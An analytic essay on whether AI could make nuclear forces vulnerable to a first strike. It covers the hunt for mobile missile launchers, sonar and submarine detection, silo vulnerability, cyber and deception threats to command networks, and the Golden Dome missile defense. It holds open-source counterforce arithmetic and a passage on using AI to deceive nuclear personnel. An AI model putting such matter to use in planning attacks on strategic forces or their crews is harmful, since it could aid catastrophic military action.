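Lieber and Press conclude that better sensors are eroding the protection mobility once gave. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, they also write that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge." Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that they acknowledge the North Korean results do not apply directly to much larger countries. China is about 80 times as large as North Korea, and both China and Russia have much stronger air defenses against drones.

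### The Cold War hunt for Soviet launchers

The United States was working on this problem long before modern AI. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) use declassified records and other sources to argue that the effort achieved more than most scholars believe. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its SS-25 road-mobile missile, President Reagan's government ordered an urgent program to attack such targets. According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force.

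Over months and years, American intelligence tried to learn how the launchers operated. An SS-25 and its vehicle weighed more than 100 tons, so they could use only certain roads. If a crew reported from "Location XYZ" and a satellite then photographed a launcher at a clearing, analysts who intercepted that name again could tell which place it referred to. AI is well suited to this work because it can compare years of signals and pictures, more than any one analyst could remember.

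The United States also started to develop a stealth drone to follow launchers inside the Soviet Union, but canceled it after the Cold War. The country worked on aiming its missiles faster, too. A 1988 analysis found that better procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. A launcher could drive 8 kilometers in that time, before the missiles began their half-hour flight.

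It is hard to judge how well all this worked. Censors removed two pages about mobile missiles from the NSA history. One of the more specific claims, that intercepted radio signals revealed the locations of Soviet rail-mobile missiles, comes from a Russian officer citing Western press reports. Long and Green make a good case that the launchers were less safe than outsiders thought, but they take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded. Even meeting the official goal would have left up to half of the launchers intact.

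American tools have improved since then. The RQ-170 stealth drone, which became public in 2009, has flown over Iran and Pakistan. Sensors small enough to be mistaken for rocks can detect passing vehicles.

### From Iraq to Iran

The best-known wartime attempt to destroy mobile launchers failed. In 1991, the United States and its allies flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud launchers. Aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 launchers and special forces about 20 more, but the official American survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single one. Most of what they hit was probably decoys or vehicles such as tanker trucks.

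Long and Green consider the 1991 hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles a poor guide to a nuclear war. American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, and the crews used telephone lines and couriers instead of radio. The attackers also used conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to a launcher than a nuclear warhead does.

Recent attacks on Iran have been far more successful. Hvylya's *Israel Claims 300 Missile Launchers Destroyed* quotes the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, who thinks Israel's 2025 campaign was arguably the first air campaign to hit mobile launchers "at scale." The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. According to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026), a launcher was likely to be struck within minutes unless its crew evaded the drones and satellites overhead.

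*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the US military used the Maven Smart System, an AI system that combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in that war. Klare describes its use against targets in general, so the success against launchers may owe more to drones and control of the air than to AI.

Progress slowed after the first days. On March 12 Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's launchers, but The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported that the number had hardly changed during a week of heavy attacks. In early April, *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (Kogan, 2026) cited a CNN report that about half had survived. That estimate includes launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed, which may explain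 some of the difference.

Losing half or two-thirds of its launchers severely weakens a country fighting a conventional war. A nuclear attacker would have to destroy a much larger share almost at once, before the surviving crews could fire. The attackers in Iran had weeks, and the Express Tribune reports that they had destroyed 80 percent of the country's air defenses.

Iran's crews also exposed themselves by firing. JINSA, a Washington research group that supports close ties with Israel, writes in *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* that launchers which kept firing were easier to find, while those that stopped were safer but no longer affected the war. Nuclear launchers do not face this choice before a first strike, because they can deter an attack without firing.

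### How crews can stay hidden

Every step in the search has a countermeasure, and most countermeasures have a cost.

| Attacker's task | Countermeasure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the vehicle | Tunnels, trees, moving under cloud | Satellites can photograph the digging, and strikes can block tunnel exits |
| Identify it | Netting, disguises, decoys | Radio signals and support vehicles can still give it away |
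| Keep track of it | Covered roads, busy intersections, jamming | Hard to defeat several kinds of sensor at once |
| Hit it in time | Moving faster and more often | Moving-target radar detects it more easily |

Tunnels completely hide the launchers inside them, but not the base around them. In 2018 researchers used commercial satellite pictures to locate a North Korean base with tunnels for missile trucks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* (2018). The National Interest's *North Korea’s Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* lists further clues, such as piles of debris, power lines and roads strong enough to carry launchers. An attacker could use AI to search a whole country for these clues long before a crisis, then watch the tunnel exits instead of every road. To Vima's *Iran’s Underground Missile Cities Have Become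 One of Its Biggest Vulnerabilities* reports that satellites photographed wrecked launchers in Iran near the bases that were supposed to protect them.

Decoys increase the number of false alarms. If a country with 100 launchers added 900 convincing copies, the classifier in the example would flag about 855 of the copies, along with 95 real launchers and 1,000 trucks. Loss suggests that a country may be able to fool AI more cheaply by making real launchers look different from the pictures used in training, or by putting launcher-shaped shells on ordinary trucks. Disguise does not always succeed. Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks* describes an American military video of these strikes, although a video of successful attacks cannot show how many disguised launchers escaped.

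Jamming can interrupt radar or cut the link between a drone and its operators. Kallenborn also suggests poisoning an opponent's training data. Jamming is easier to arrange, but it may reveal where the attacker should look. Poisoned data would work only if the attacker failed to notice it.

Speed helps a launcher most in the final minutes before warheads arrive. Li calculates that it would take about 40 warheads to destroy a launcher moving at 90 kilometers per hour on average roads, but only eight at 40 kilometers per hour. But few vehicles that heavy can drive so fast, and a faster launcher is easier to spot with moving-target radar.

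For peacetime, Li instead recommends moving launchers only occasionally, in cloudy weather, and hiding them in between. That gives radar satellites few chances to follow them. But a launcher that stays put for weeks gives an opponent more time to find it, and AI can compare each new picture of the site with all the earlier ones.

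## Can AI find ballistic missile submarines?

AI will probably let navies detect submarines from somewhat farther away, but not far enough to find American missile submarines in the open ocean. Chinese and Russian submarines are more exposed because they are noisier and patrol smaller areas near their own coasts.

### How sonar works

Radar waves and light penetrate seawater to a depth of between a few centimeters and 100 meters, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study of submarine hunting in a warming ocean. Sound can travel hundreds and sometimes thousands of kilometers, so navies search mainly with sonar. Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. It works even against a very quiet submarine, but the submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from farther away than the searcher can hear the echo. Passive sonar does not reveal the searcher because it only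 listens, mostly for low-pitched noise from machinery and propellers.

Passive sonar detects a submarine if

SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

Every term is in decibels, a scale on which adding 3 doubles the intensity of a sound and adding 10 multiplies it by ten. The source level (SL) is the loudness of the submarine, the transmission loss (TL) is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar, and the noise level (NL) is the loudness of the surrounding sea. Array gain (AG) comes from using many hydrophones (underwater microphones) to listen in one direction at a time. Processing gain (PG) comes from analyzing the signal. The detection threshold (DT) is how far a signal must stand out before the system reports a submarine. Lowering it catches fainter submarines but causes more false alarms.

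Suppose a submarine has a source level of 110 decibels, the sea noise is 60, the array adds 20, processing adds 15 and the threshold is 5. The sonar can then detect the submarine if the transmission loss is no more than 110 − 60 + 20 + 15 − 5 = 80 decibels. If the sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss at a distance of r meters is 20 log₁₀ r, which reaches 80 decibels at 10 kilometers.

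The table shows the results of this calculation for the submarine noise estimates from *Climate Change and Military Power*. These estimates are rough, come from open sources, and cover nuclear-powered submarines in general, not only those that carry ballistic missiles.

| Submarines | Noise, in decibels | Detection range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet, 1970s and early 1980s | 150–170 | 1,000 km or more |
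| Soviet, later 1980s | 110–130 | 10–100 km |
| Chinese, recent | 110–120 | 10–32 km |
| Russian, 2010s | About 110 | 10 km |
| American, 2010s | About 95 | 1.8 km |

### How the United States followed Soviet submarines

In the 1950s the United States began placing hydrophones on the ocean floor to listen for Soviet submarines. The US Navy could eventually tell which individual submarine it had detected. American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, also trailed Soviet missile submarines. The American submarines were much quieter, so they could stay close enough to hear the Soviet ones without being detected.

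*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, as saying of the Navy's success in tracking Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." In 1986 the Navy announced that it would attack these submarines during a conventional war. Jeremiah was describing his own service's success, and even if the Navy knew where the submarines were, it might not have been able to sink them all before any could fire. Still, the Cold War record is the best reason to take new detection technology seriously, because a force built to stay hidden was for years much easier to find than the Soviet Union intended.

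The American advantage depended on Soviet submarines being noisy. In one example, reducing a submarine's noise from 150 to 110 decibels shrinks the detection range from 1,000 kilometers to 10. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to search with, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

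### What a better algorithm buys

If AI adds 3 decibels of processing gain, the sonar in the example can tolerate a loss of 83 decibels. Under spherical spreading, this extends its range from 10 kilometers to about 14 and doubles the area it covers. In shallow water, or in a layer of the sea that traps sound, the sound spreads mainly sideways and the loss grows only as 10 log₁₀ r. Under this cylindrical spreading, 3 decibels double the range and quadruple the area.

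A longer detection range helps a moving searcher less than a fixed one, because the width of the strip it sweeps grows in proportion to the range, while the area a fixed searcher covers grows with the square of the range. In an example from Stefanick, five Chinese or Russian missile submarines hide in 3 million square kilometers, each in its own region of 600,000. Two American attack submarines search each region at 10 kilometers per hour and detect anything within 10 kilometers. Each pair sweeps 400 square kilometers an hour, so it could cover its region in about 63 days.

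If the missile submarine is moving, it may slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after time t is then

1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the 63 days. The chance reaches 95 percent only after about 180 days, and even then the chance of having found all five is 77 percent. After 60 days it is about 10 percent.

A 3-decibel gain would raise that 60-day figure to about 23 percent under spherical spreading and 45 percent under cylindrical spreading, so a modest improvement in sonar could matter in these smaller seas. But the example favors the hunters, because they already know the boundaries of each region, have no false alarms and are not being hunted themselves.

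American patrol areas are about ten times as large, and American submarines are quieter. If hunters could detect them only within 1.8 kilometers, as in the table, the 180-day search would take about 28 years. A gain of 3 decibels would shorten that to about 20 years. Bringing it back to 180 days would require a gain of about 35 decibels under spherical spreading, or 18 under cylindrical.

### How far AI has improved sonar

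In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) assessed the technologies that analysts most often expect to expose submarines. Sanchez found that only one, using AI to process passive sonar, would improve detection, and expects gradual gains rather than a breakthrough. Sanchez concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The study's evidence on algorithms comes from unclassified research, so a secret program might perform better, but it would have to be enormously better to supply the 18 or 35 decibels in the example.

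AI can help most by reducing false alarms. A search over a large area may involve a million decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If a program wrongly reports a submarine once in 10,000 decisions, operators get 100 false alarms an hour. They can raise the detection threshold to reduce these, but then they also miss submarines that sound faint. A program that is better at recognizing merchant ships, whales and rain would let them keep the threshold low.

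According to Stefanick, neural networks have worked best in sonar when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics and older methods of signal processing. They still perform worse when the signal is faint compared with the noise, as it usually is with a quiet submarine. Nobody has published a thorough test of how well they perform as noise and sound transmission change from place to place. Training them is probably also difficult, because a navy can record merchant ships every day but may have very few recordings of a foreign missile submarine on patrol.

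The US Navy tested an AI sonar program at RIMPAC 2026, a large multinational exercise off Hawaii. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the program, reports that two helicopters used it to hunt an undersea target with sonobuoys, floating sensors that aircraft drop into the water. It let a crew monitor up to eight buoys at once, twice as many as before. If the buoys are far enough apart, that doubles the area monitored, the same increase that a 3-decibel gain would give under spherical spreading.

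When the helicopters picked up a new sound, operators on the ground labeled it, retrained the program in under five minutes and sent the update back by radio. This addresses a real weakness of military AI. *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes it as the difficulty of keeping a program relevant while conditions change. But somebody must first record the new sound and identify it correctly. Lockheed Martin says the exercise proved that the system finds threats faster than traditional methods, but its announcement includes no detection ranges or false-alarm rates to support that.

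### The 5 percent claim

A Chinese study published in August 2025 is much more ambitious. *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, Chen's report for the South China Morning Post, describes an AI system from the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The system combines data from sonobuoys, underwater sensors and radar with the temperature and saltiness of the water, and then directs the hunt. In the institute's computer simulations, the system located the submarine in about 95 percent of cases, even though the submarine could zigzag, lie still or release decoys.

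News reports disagree about what the remaining 5 percent means. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) treats it as the share of submarines that the system fails to detect. heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape* treats it as a submarine's chance of surviving after the system has located it. The second claim would be much weaker, because a missile submarine's main protection is that nobody knows where to start looking.

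Even a 95 percent detection rate would not make a large ocean practical to search. If one group of buoys covers 1,000 square kilometers, searching 10 million square kilometers means placing buoys at 10,000 locations. If ten submarines were hiding there, the system would find nine or ten, but a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent at each location would add about 100 false contacts. Helicopters would also have to reach all 10,000 locations, most of them far from China.

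Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunts more successful by combining data and helping people decide. But he thought the idea of a fully networked system looked optimistic, given the complexity of the underwater environment and the continuing competition between submarines and sensors. DW also suggests that publicizing the study may be a form of psychological warfare. The simulations are reasonable evidence that AI could help a helicopter crew keep track of a submarine that is trying to escape, but weak evidence that China could find American missile submarines in the first place.

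### A warming ocean

While AI raises processing gain, climate change will alter transmission loss. The temperature and saltiness of seawater affect the speed of sound, and differences in speed bend the sound up or down. *Climate Change and Military Power* compares simulations of sound in the conditions of 1970–1999 with simulations for 2070–2099 under a high-emissions forecast. All the simulated passive sonars could tolerate a transmission loss of 80 decibels, as in the earlier example.

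Beyond the Bay of Biscay, the maximum range for detecting a submarine at a depth of 200 meters fell from 60 kilometers to less than 20. In the Greenland Sea, the range for a submarine at 300 meters fell from 60 kilometers to just over 20. Under spherical spreading, a drop of that size is equivalent to losing nearly 10 decibels, enough to cancel three 3-decibel gains from AI. The range fell less in the Philippine Sea and hardly changed in the South China Sea.

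In some places detection became easier. A submarine 100 meters deep beyond the Bay of Biscay could be detected from almost 100 kilometers away, up from about 10, though its captain could avoid this by going deeper. These changes would take most of a century, and the simulations hold sea noise and technology constant, so they show the direction of the effect more reliably than they predict what a navy will be able to hear in 2040.

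### Magnetism, radar and lasers

Some researchers expect sensors that do not use sound to matter more than sonar. An article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that networked drones, radar satellites and better magnetic sensors will make it harder for even the quietest submarine to hide.

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Existing detectors can pick up this distortion from about 1 to 1.5 kilometers away, so aircraft use them mainly to confirm what sonar has found. Some developers claim that quantum sensors, which measure the field through its effect on atoms, could reach 6 kilometers. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so extending the range from 1 kilometer to 6 requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. National Security Journal reports that Chinese researchers have tested a quantum sensor on a drone.

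A drone with a detection range of 6 kilometers, flying at 300 kilometers per hour, would sweep 3,600 square kilometers an hour, nine times as much as the two attack submarines in Stefanick's example. But a more sensitive instrument also picks up more natural magnetic disturbance. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an undergraduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warns that it is difficult to tell a submarine from this background. Coy concludes that quantum sensors may improve detection but are unlikely to undermine nuclear deterrence. Sanchez is more skeptical, and argued in a talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (SSBN is the naval abbreviation for a ballistic missile submarine), that quantum sensors do not address the limits that hold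 back detection today. AI might help filter the background, but an enemy could build decoys with a similar magnetic signal.

Radar satellites can search for a submarine's wake instead of its hull. Water disturbed by the submarine can rise and change the pattern of waves on the surface, an effect that American and Soviet scientists studied from the 1970s. The effect is strongest when a submarine moves fast near the surface in calm weather. A missile submarine on patrol moves slowly and stays deep, so its trace on the surface is extremely weak, and a program sensitive enough to detect it would also flag many natural wave patterns. Cheaper satellites would make it possible to image the sea more often, but they would not make the trace any stronger.

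Lasers can detect submerged objects in clear water, but they are blocked by clouds, which cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometers per second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 meters wide three times. If each pulse lit a spot 10 meters across, one beam would take about four and a half years to cover 10 million square kilometers. Anything else of about the same size would also look like a submarine. Sanchez concludes that both lasers and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond what now seems plausible.

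### Seabed arrays and trailing drones

Hydrophones on the seabed work best in narrow passages. Chinese naval researchers estimated how well American and Japanese arrays could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometers wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. A large seabed array could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometers and a fast one at 50 to 90. Covering the strait would take 25 arrays at a detection range of 5 kilometers, but five at 30 kilometers. AI suits this kind of detection because each array stays in one place and collects years of data on the local noise.

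If each sensor could hear an American submarine within 1.8 kilometers, it would cover about 10 square kilometers, and covering 10 million square kilometers of ocean this way would require about a million sensors. A 3-decibel gain would still require about half a million.

Following a submarine from port avoids the need to search for it, and underwater drones might do this more cheaply than attack submarines. But passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, not the distance to its source. To work out the distance, a single follower has to maneuver more than its target, which takes speed and energy. A Chinese analysis of one American drone design found that an improved power system could carry it 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers per hour. At that speed it would run out of energy after about 12 days, and another drone would have to take over.

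Nobody would know in advance where the handover would happen. Stefanick assumes that a drone could signal to its replacement over 10 kilometers, so replacements would have to wait at 10-kilometer intervals across the patrol area. Covering 10 million square kilometers would take 100,000 drones. If they could signal over 30 kilometers, the number would fall to about 11,000, but the signals would have to be louder and the submarine's crew would be more likely to hear them. A small nuclear reactor would remove the energy limit but make the drone nearly as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

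A hunter could instead attach a beacon to the submarine's hull. But the owner could search the hull before each patrol, and any signal strong enough for the hunter to detect from far away would also alert the owner.

### Hiding near home

American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of the Atlantic and Pacific. The US Navy guards them on the way out of port but mostly leaves them alone after that. China would struggle to follow them. *Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a growing Chinese network of seabed sensors, patrol aircraft, drones and surveillance ships. But the network is strongest inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and China's ability to hunt submarines beyond the chain is still much more limited.

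Chinese and Russian missile submarines have bases close to American allies, and sensors may detect them as they leave. Both countries therefore keep them mainly in "bastions", nearby seas that their aircraft, warships and coastal sensors can protect. Russia's bastions probably include the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's probably include the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. Longer-range missiles make it easier for the submarines to stay there. China's JL-3 can fly about 10,000 kilometers, far enough to reach much of the continental United States from suitable waters.

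Experts disagree about how exposed the Chinese submarines are. DW reports that enemy sensors can easily locate them in the shallow water near their bases on Hainan Island. Erickson expects the future Type 096 to be China's first truly survivable missile submarine. But James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer whom Stefanick quotes, told Congress in 2018 that the boats were "not so loud" that the United States could be confident of finding them after a crisis had begun. Much of the disagreement is about timing. An attack submarine already waiting outside the port only has to follow the missile submarines when they leave, while one that arrives after they have dispersed may have to search for months.

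Inside a bastion, the defender can search for the attack submarines that are hunting its missile submarines. Suppose an American attack submarine would take an average of 60 days to find a Chinese missile submarine, and China's sensors would take an average of 20 days to find the attack submarine. If both searches are random, the Chinese sensors succeed first three times out of four. China could shorten its search by adding sensors or by using active sonar, since it has less need to hide in its own waters. A missile submarine can also sail past friendly sensors to expose any submarine following it, a practice known since the Cold War as delousing.

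Decoys would slow the search further. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine may be enough, because shallow water removes some of the sounds that would reveal a fake. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometers, though outsiders cannot confirm how well it works. AI could generate more convincing sounds, but Stefanick expects them only to improve on recordings. Russia and China also have large stocks of naval mines, including remotely controlled Chinese ones.

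Stefanick argues that new technology, including AI, will help protect missile submarines more than it helps find them. Defenders can install sensors close to home and train their programs on years of local recordings, while an attacker has to bring equipment from far away and keep it hidden. This is a forecast about costs, not a test result, and it is strongest for submarines that have left port unobserved. Trailing missile submarines from port would occupy a large part of the American attack submarine force. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would also need those attack submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

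## Can AI help against silos, command networks and missiles in flight?

An attacker does not need to search for an opponent's silos, air bases and main command bunkers. Silos have become far easier to destroy since the 1980s, but AI had almost no part in that. AI could do more to disrupt the command network used to order retaliation, and to help missile defenses intercept the few weapons that survive a first strike.

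### How silos lost much of their protection

A hardened silo protects its missile only if the attacking warhead lands far enough away. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is eroding this protection as well as forces' ability to hide. According to their summary for the Belfer Center, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017.

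Analysts often estimate this chance as

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where R is the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo, and C is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. For a warhead of the same power, going from 9 to 90 percent means cutting C to about a fifth. A more powerful warhead has a larger R and needs less improvement in accuracy.

If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos, about 331 silos survive at the 1985 figure and about four at the 2017 figure. In the same attack, about three of China's 320 new silos would survive at the 2017 figure, close to the two or three that survive in the CSIS model of an American strike in 2035. American silos look safer in the simulations that Montoya and Kemp cite, where a Russian warhead destroys the silo it targets only about half the time.

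Lieber and Press credit this gain to better missile guidance and better ways of determining a submarine's position, since an error in the launch position makes the missile miss by a similar amount. They mention AI once in their summary, in a list of advances that add to the effect of accuracy and sensing. The improvement was also complete before the current generation of AI.

AI can add little more against silos, because better accuracy does not make up for missiles that break down. Suppose 90 percent of missiles work and each warhead that arrives has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo. Two warheads per silo would then leave about 14 of 400 silos intact, and perfect accuracy would still leave four. Leitenberg (2026) lists reliability among the constraints on a counterforce attack, along with bias and fratricide. Bias is an error that shifts every warhead the same way, so the second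 would miss as the first did. Planners might not discover a bias beforehand, because test flights do not follow the routes of a real attack. Fratricide happens when one warhead's explosion disables another on its way in.

Critics have mostly attacked parts of the argument other than the estimate for silos. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for extending the argument to American missile submarines.

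Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. Lieber and Press think low-yield nuclear weapons, or even conventional ones, could already destroy some of these targets. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects AI-assisted research to continue this trend and perhaps cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Fewer deaths might make a strike easier for leaders to contemplate, though they would not make it more likely to succeed.

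### The drone attack on Russian airfields

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby. One of the bases, Belaya, is about 4,300 kilometers from the Ukrainian border. Shaw and colleagues write that the drones reportedly hit bombers able to carry nuclear weapons.

AI seems to have played a supporting role in the attack. Shaw and colleagues cite it as an example of both autonomous swarms and remote control, but don't say how much each contributed. Ukraine's security service said that people steered the drones and that AI took over when some lost their signal. The attackers used trucks for the hardest part, bringing short-range drones within reach of aircraft parked in the open.

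Autonomy would matter more against a defender who jams radio links, because a drone that can recognize a bomber by itself does not need a link. In 2019 Kallenborn warned that autonomous weapons could attack command posts and early warning systems as well as the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and that large numbers of cheap ones could overwhelm defenses. A large warning radar is about as exposed as a parked bomber, and losing the radar could leave a satellite alarm without the second sensor needed to confirm it.

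But small drones can destroy only a small part of the forces targeted in a disarming strike. Bombers account for only about 11 percent of Russia's deployed warheads, and a drone's small explosive charge would not break open a silo. The attacker would also have to hide trucks near many bases at once. If police searched a single truck the day before, they could give the country strategic warning.

### Delay and doubt in the command network

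An attacker can weaken retaliation without destroying the NC3 network. Winter-Levy suggested on 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack might simply delay retaliation while the attacker went after the victim's submarines and mobile launchers.

Delay most harms a state that relies on firing its silo missiles on warning. A 30-minute attack leaves at most about 21 minutes between the first satellite alert and the start of the launch sequence. A fault that interrupted the leaders' conference for ten minutes would use almost half of that time. In the earlier example of 400 silo missiles, lowering the chance of launching in time from 54 to 30 percent would reduce the expected number available from 223 to 131. The same delay would not endanger submarines unless the attacker had already found them.

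Doubt could have a similar effect. Some of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed worry that an enemy could feed a president false information before or during a crisis. That information might make a real attack look like an error, or suggest that part of the force was unready or disloyal. The enemy would not need to break into a command system to do this, since forged audio of a trusted adviser could reach a leader over an ordinary phone.

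An enemy could also use AI against the people who run nuclear forces. AI could identify them from phone and app data sold by brokers, and write each of them a different deceptive message. Background checks look for staff who are already disloyal or open to blackmail, and may miss someone an enemy starts to manipulate later. These fears are plausible, but Shaw and colleagues' examples, such as targeted political messages on Facebook, come from outside the nuclear field.

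Several kinds of protection make it hard to silence a nuclear command network completely:

- **Separate channels.** States send orders over different frequencies and use different software for different links. Some of the equipment is so old that it is barely digital.
- **Deep bunkers.** Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI does not change this, because finding the bunker was never the problem.
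- **Command aircraft.** The curvature of the Earth limits how far away radar can detect them, though AI might help an attacker track them or the mobile command posts on land.
- **Standing orders.** A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. Russia's Perimeter serves a similar purpose.

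If a launch order travels by five separate channels and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five is only 59 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of blocking all five, the attacker would need a 99.8 percent chance against each. These figures assume that the channels fail independently. If several channels use the same component, one flaw could disable them all, and that risk grows as states replace old equipment with systems that contain more software.

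AI can already find serious flaws in software, which makes cyberattack the most plausible way for it to threaten NC3. But AI works best when it can examine the code, and the code in these networks is secret. The defenders have all of it and can use AI to look for flaws and repair them first. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

An attacker also has no safe way to test its tools. Trying them on the real network could look like the beginning of a first strike. The attacker could practice on a copy of the network, but the copy would be only as good as the attacker's intelligence about the original. AI could run many more trials on the copy, but it would not supply the missing facts. Even after a successful break-in, the defender might change the software the next week. To know whether the attack would still work, the attacker would have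 to stay inside the network, and the chance of discovery would grow each day.

### A shield against the survivors

A missile defense that would fail against a full attack might still cope with the weapons left after a first strike. Suppose the victim has 50 warheads left and launches them all. If the defense stops 90 percent, five arrive. If the victim could launch 1,500, the same percentage would let 150 through, and a real defense would run out of interceptors long before it stopped the other 1,350. Pimpale regards missile defense as what makes a disarming strike workable, since even a well-planned strike will probably miss some weapons.

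The United States now has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of success at 55 percent. If it fired all 44 at different warheads in a group of 50, it would stop about 24, and 26 would arrive. Against 11 warheads, it could fire four interceptors at each and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently of one another, but a decoy that fooled the first interceptor would probably fool the other three.

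American missile defense is therefore a greater worry for China than for Russia. If only two or three Chinese silo missiles survived an attack, the existing interceptors might stop them. A single Chinese missile submarine that escaped could add a dozen more missiles.

### Where Golden Dome stands

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defense, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from every kind of opponent, including Russia and China. He later said that it would stop very close to 100 percent of the missiles. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, the program's director, described a more modest plan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a first stage due in 2028 will link existing systems to protect against surprise attacks on national leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. A second stage,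 due in 2035, will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

If Golden Dome protected leaders from a surprise attack, the United States could more easily wait out a doubtful alarm. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Tom Karako of CSIS argued that the program is also partly meant to defeat long-range conventional attacks, which an enemy could now launch against the United States in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation. Neither purpose involves a first strike, but Russian and Chinese planners have to consider what the same interceptors could do after a US first strike.

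So far the Golden Dome program has mainly tested software. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked the command system and the links from sensors to weapons. The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors," but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details of the tests are scarce. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

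The administration's cost estimates differ greatly from those in the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), as the table shows.

| Estimate | Period covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, May 2025 | About three years | $175 billion |
| General Guetlein, March 2026 | 10 years | $185 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | 20 years | $1.2 trillion |
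| The same system without interceptors in space | 20 years | $448 billion |

The Pentagon had not released its design, so the budget office priced a hypothetical system that would carry out the president's order. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes Guetlein telling lawmakers that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out." But the Pentagon also refused to brief the budget office. The office suspects that the real plan is smaller than the order implies, or that other parts of the defense budget will pay for some of it. According to Defense One, Guetlein told Congress that the space-based interceptors will not go into production if they prove too expensive. His lower figure may therefore be for a much less ambitious shield.

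Funding even for that is uncertain. The Pentagon asked for most of the 2027 funding, $17.1 billion, through a special budget bill that Congress may not pass. In November Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the roughly $400 million in the regular request, and called for an independent cost estimate.

### Why interceptors in space cost so much

A space-based interceptor is a satellite that rams a missile while the missile's motor is still burning. Hitting it that early has a large advantage, because it has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But the motor burns for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor must already be close by, in an orbit 300 to 500 kilometers high. Satellites that low cannot stay above one place, so at any moment most of them are too far from the launch site to reach the missile in time.

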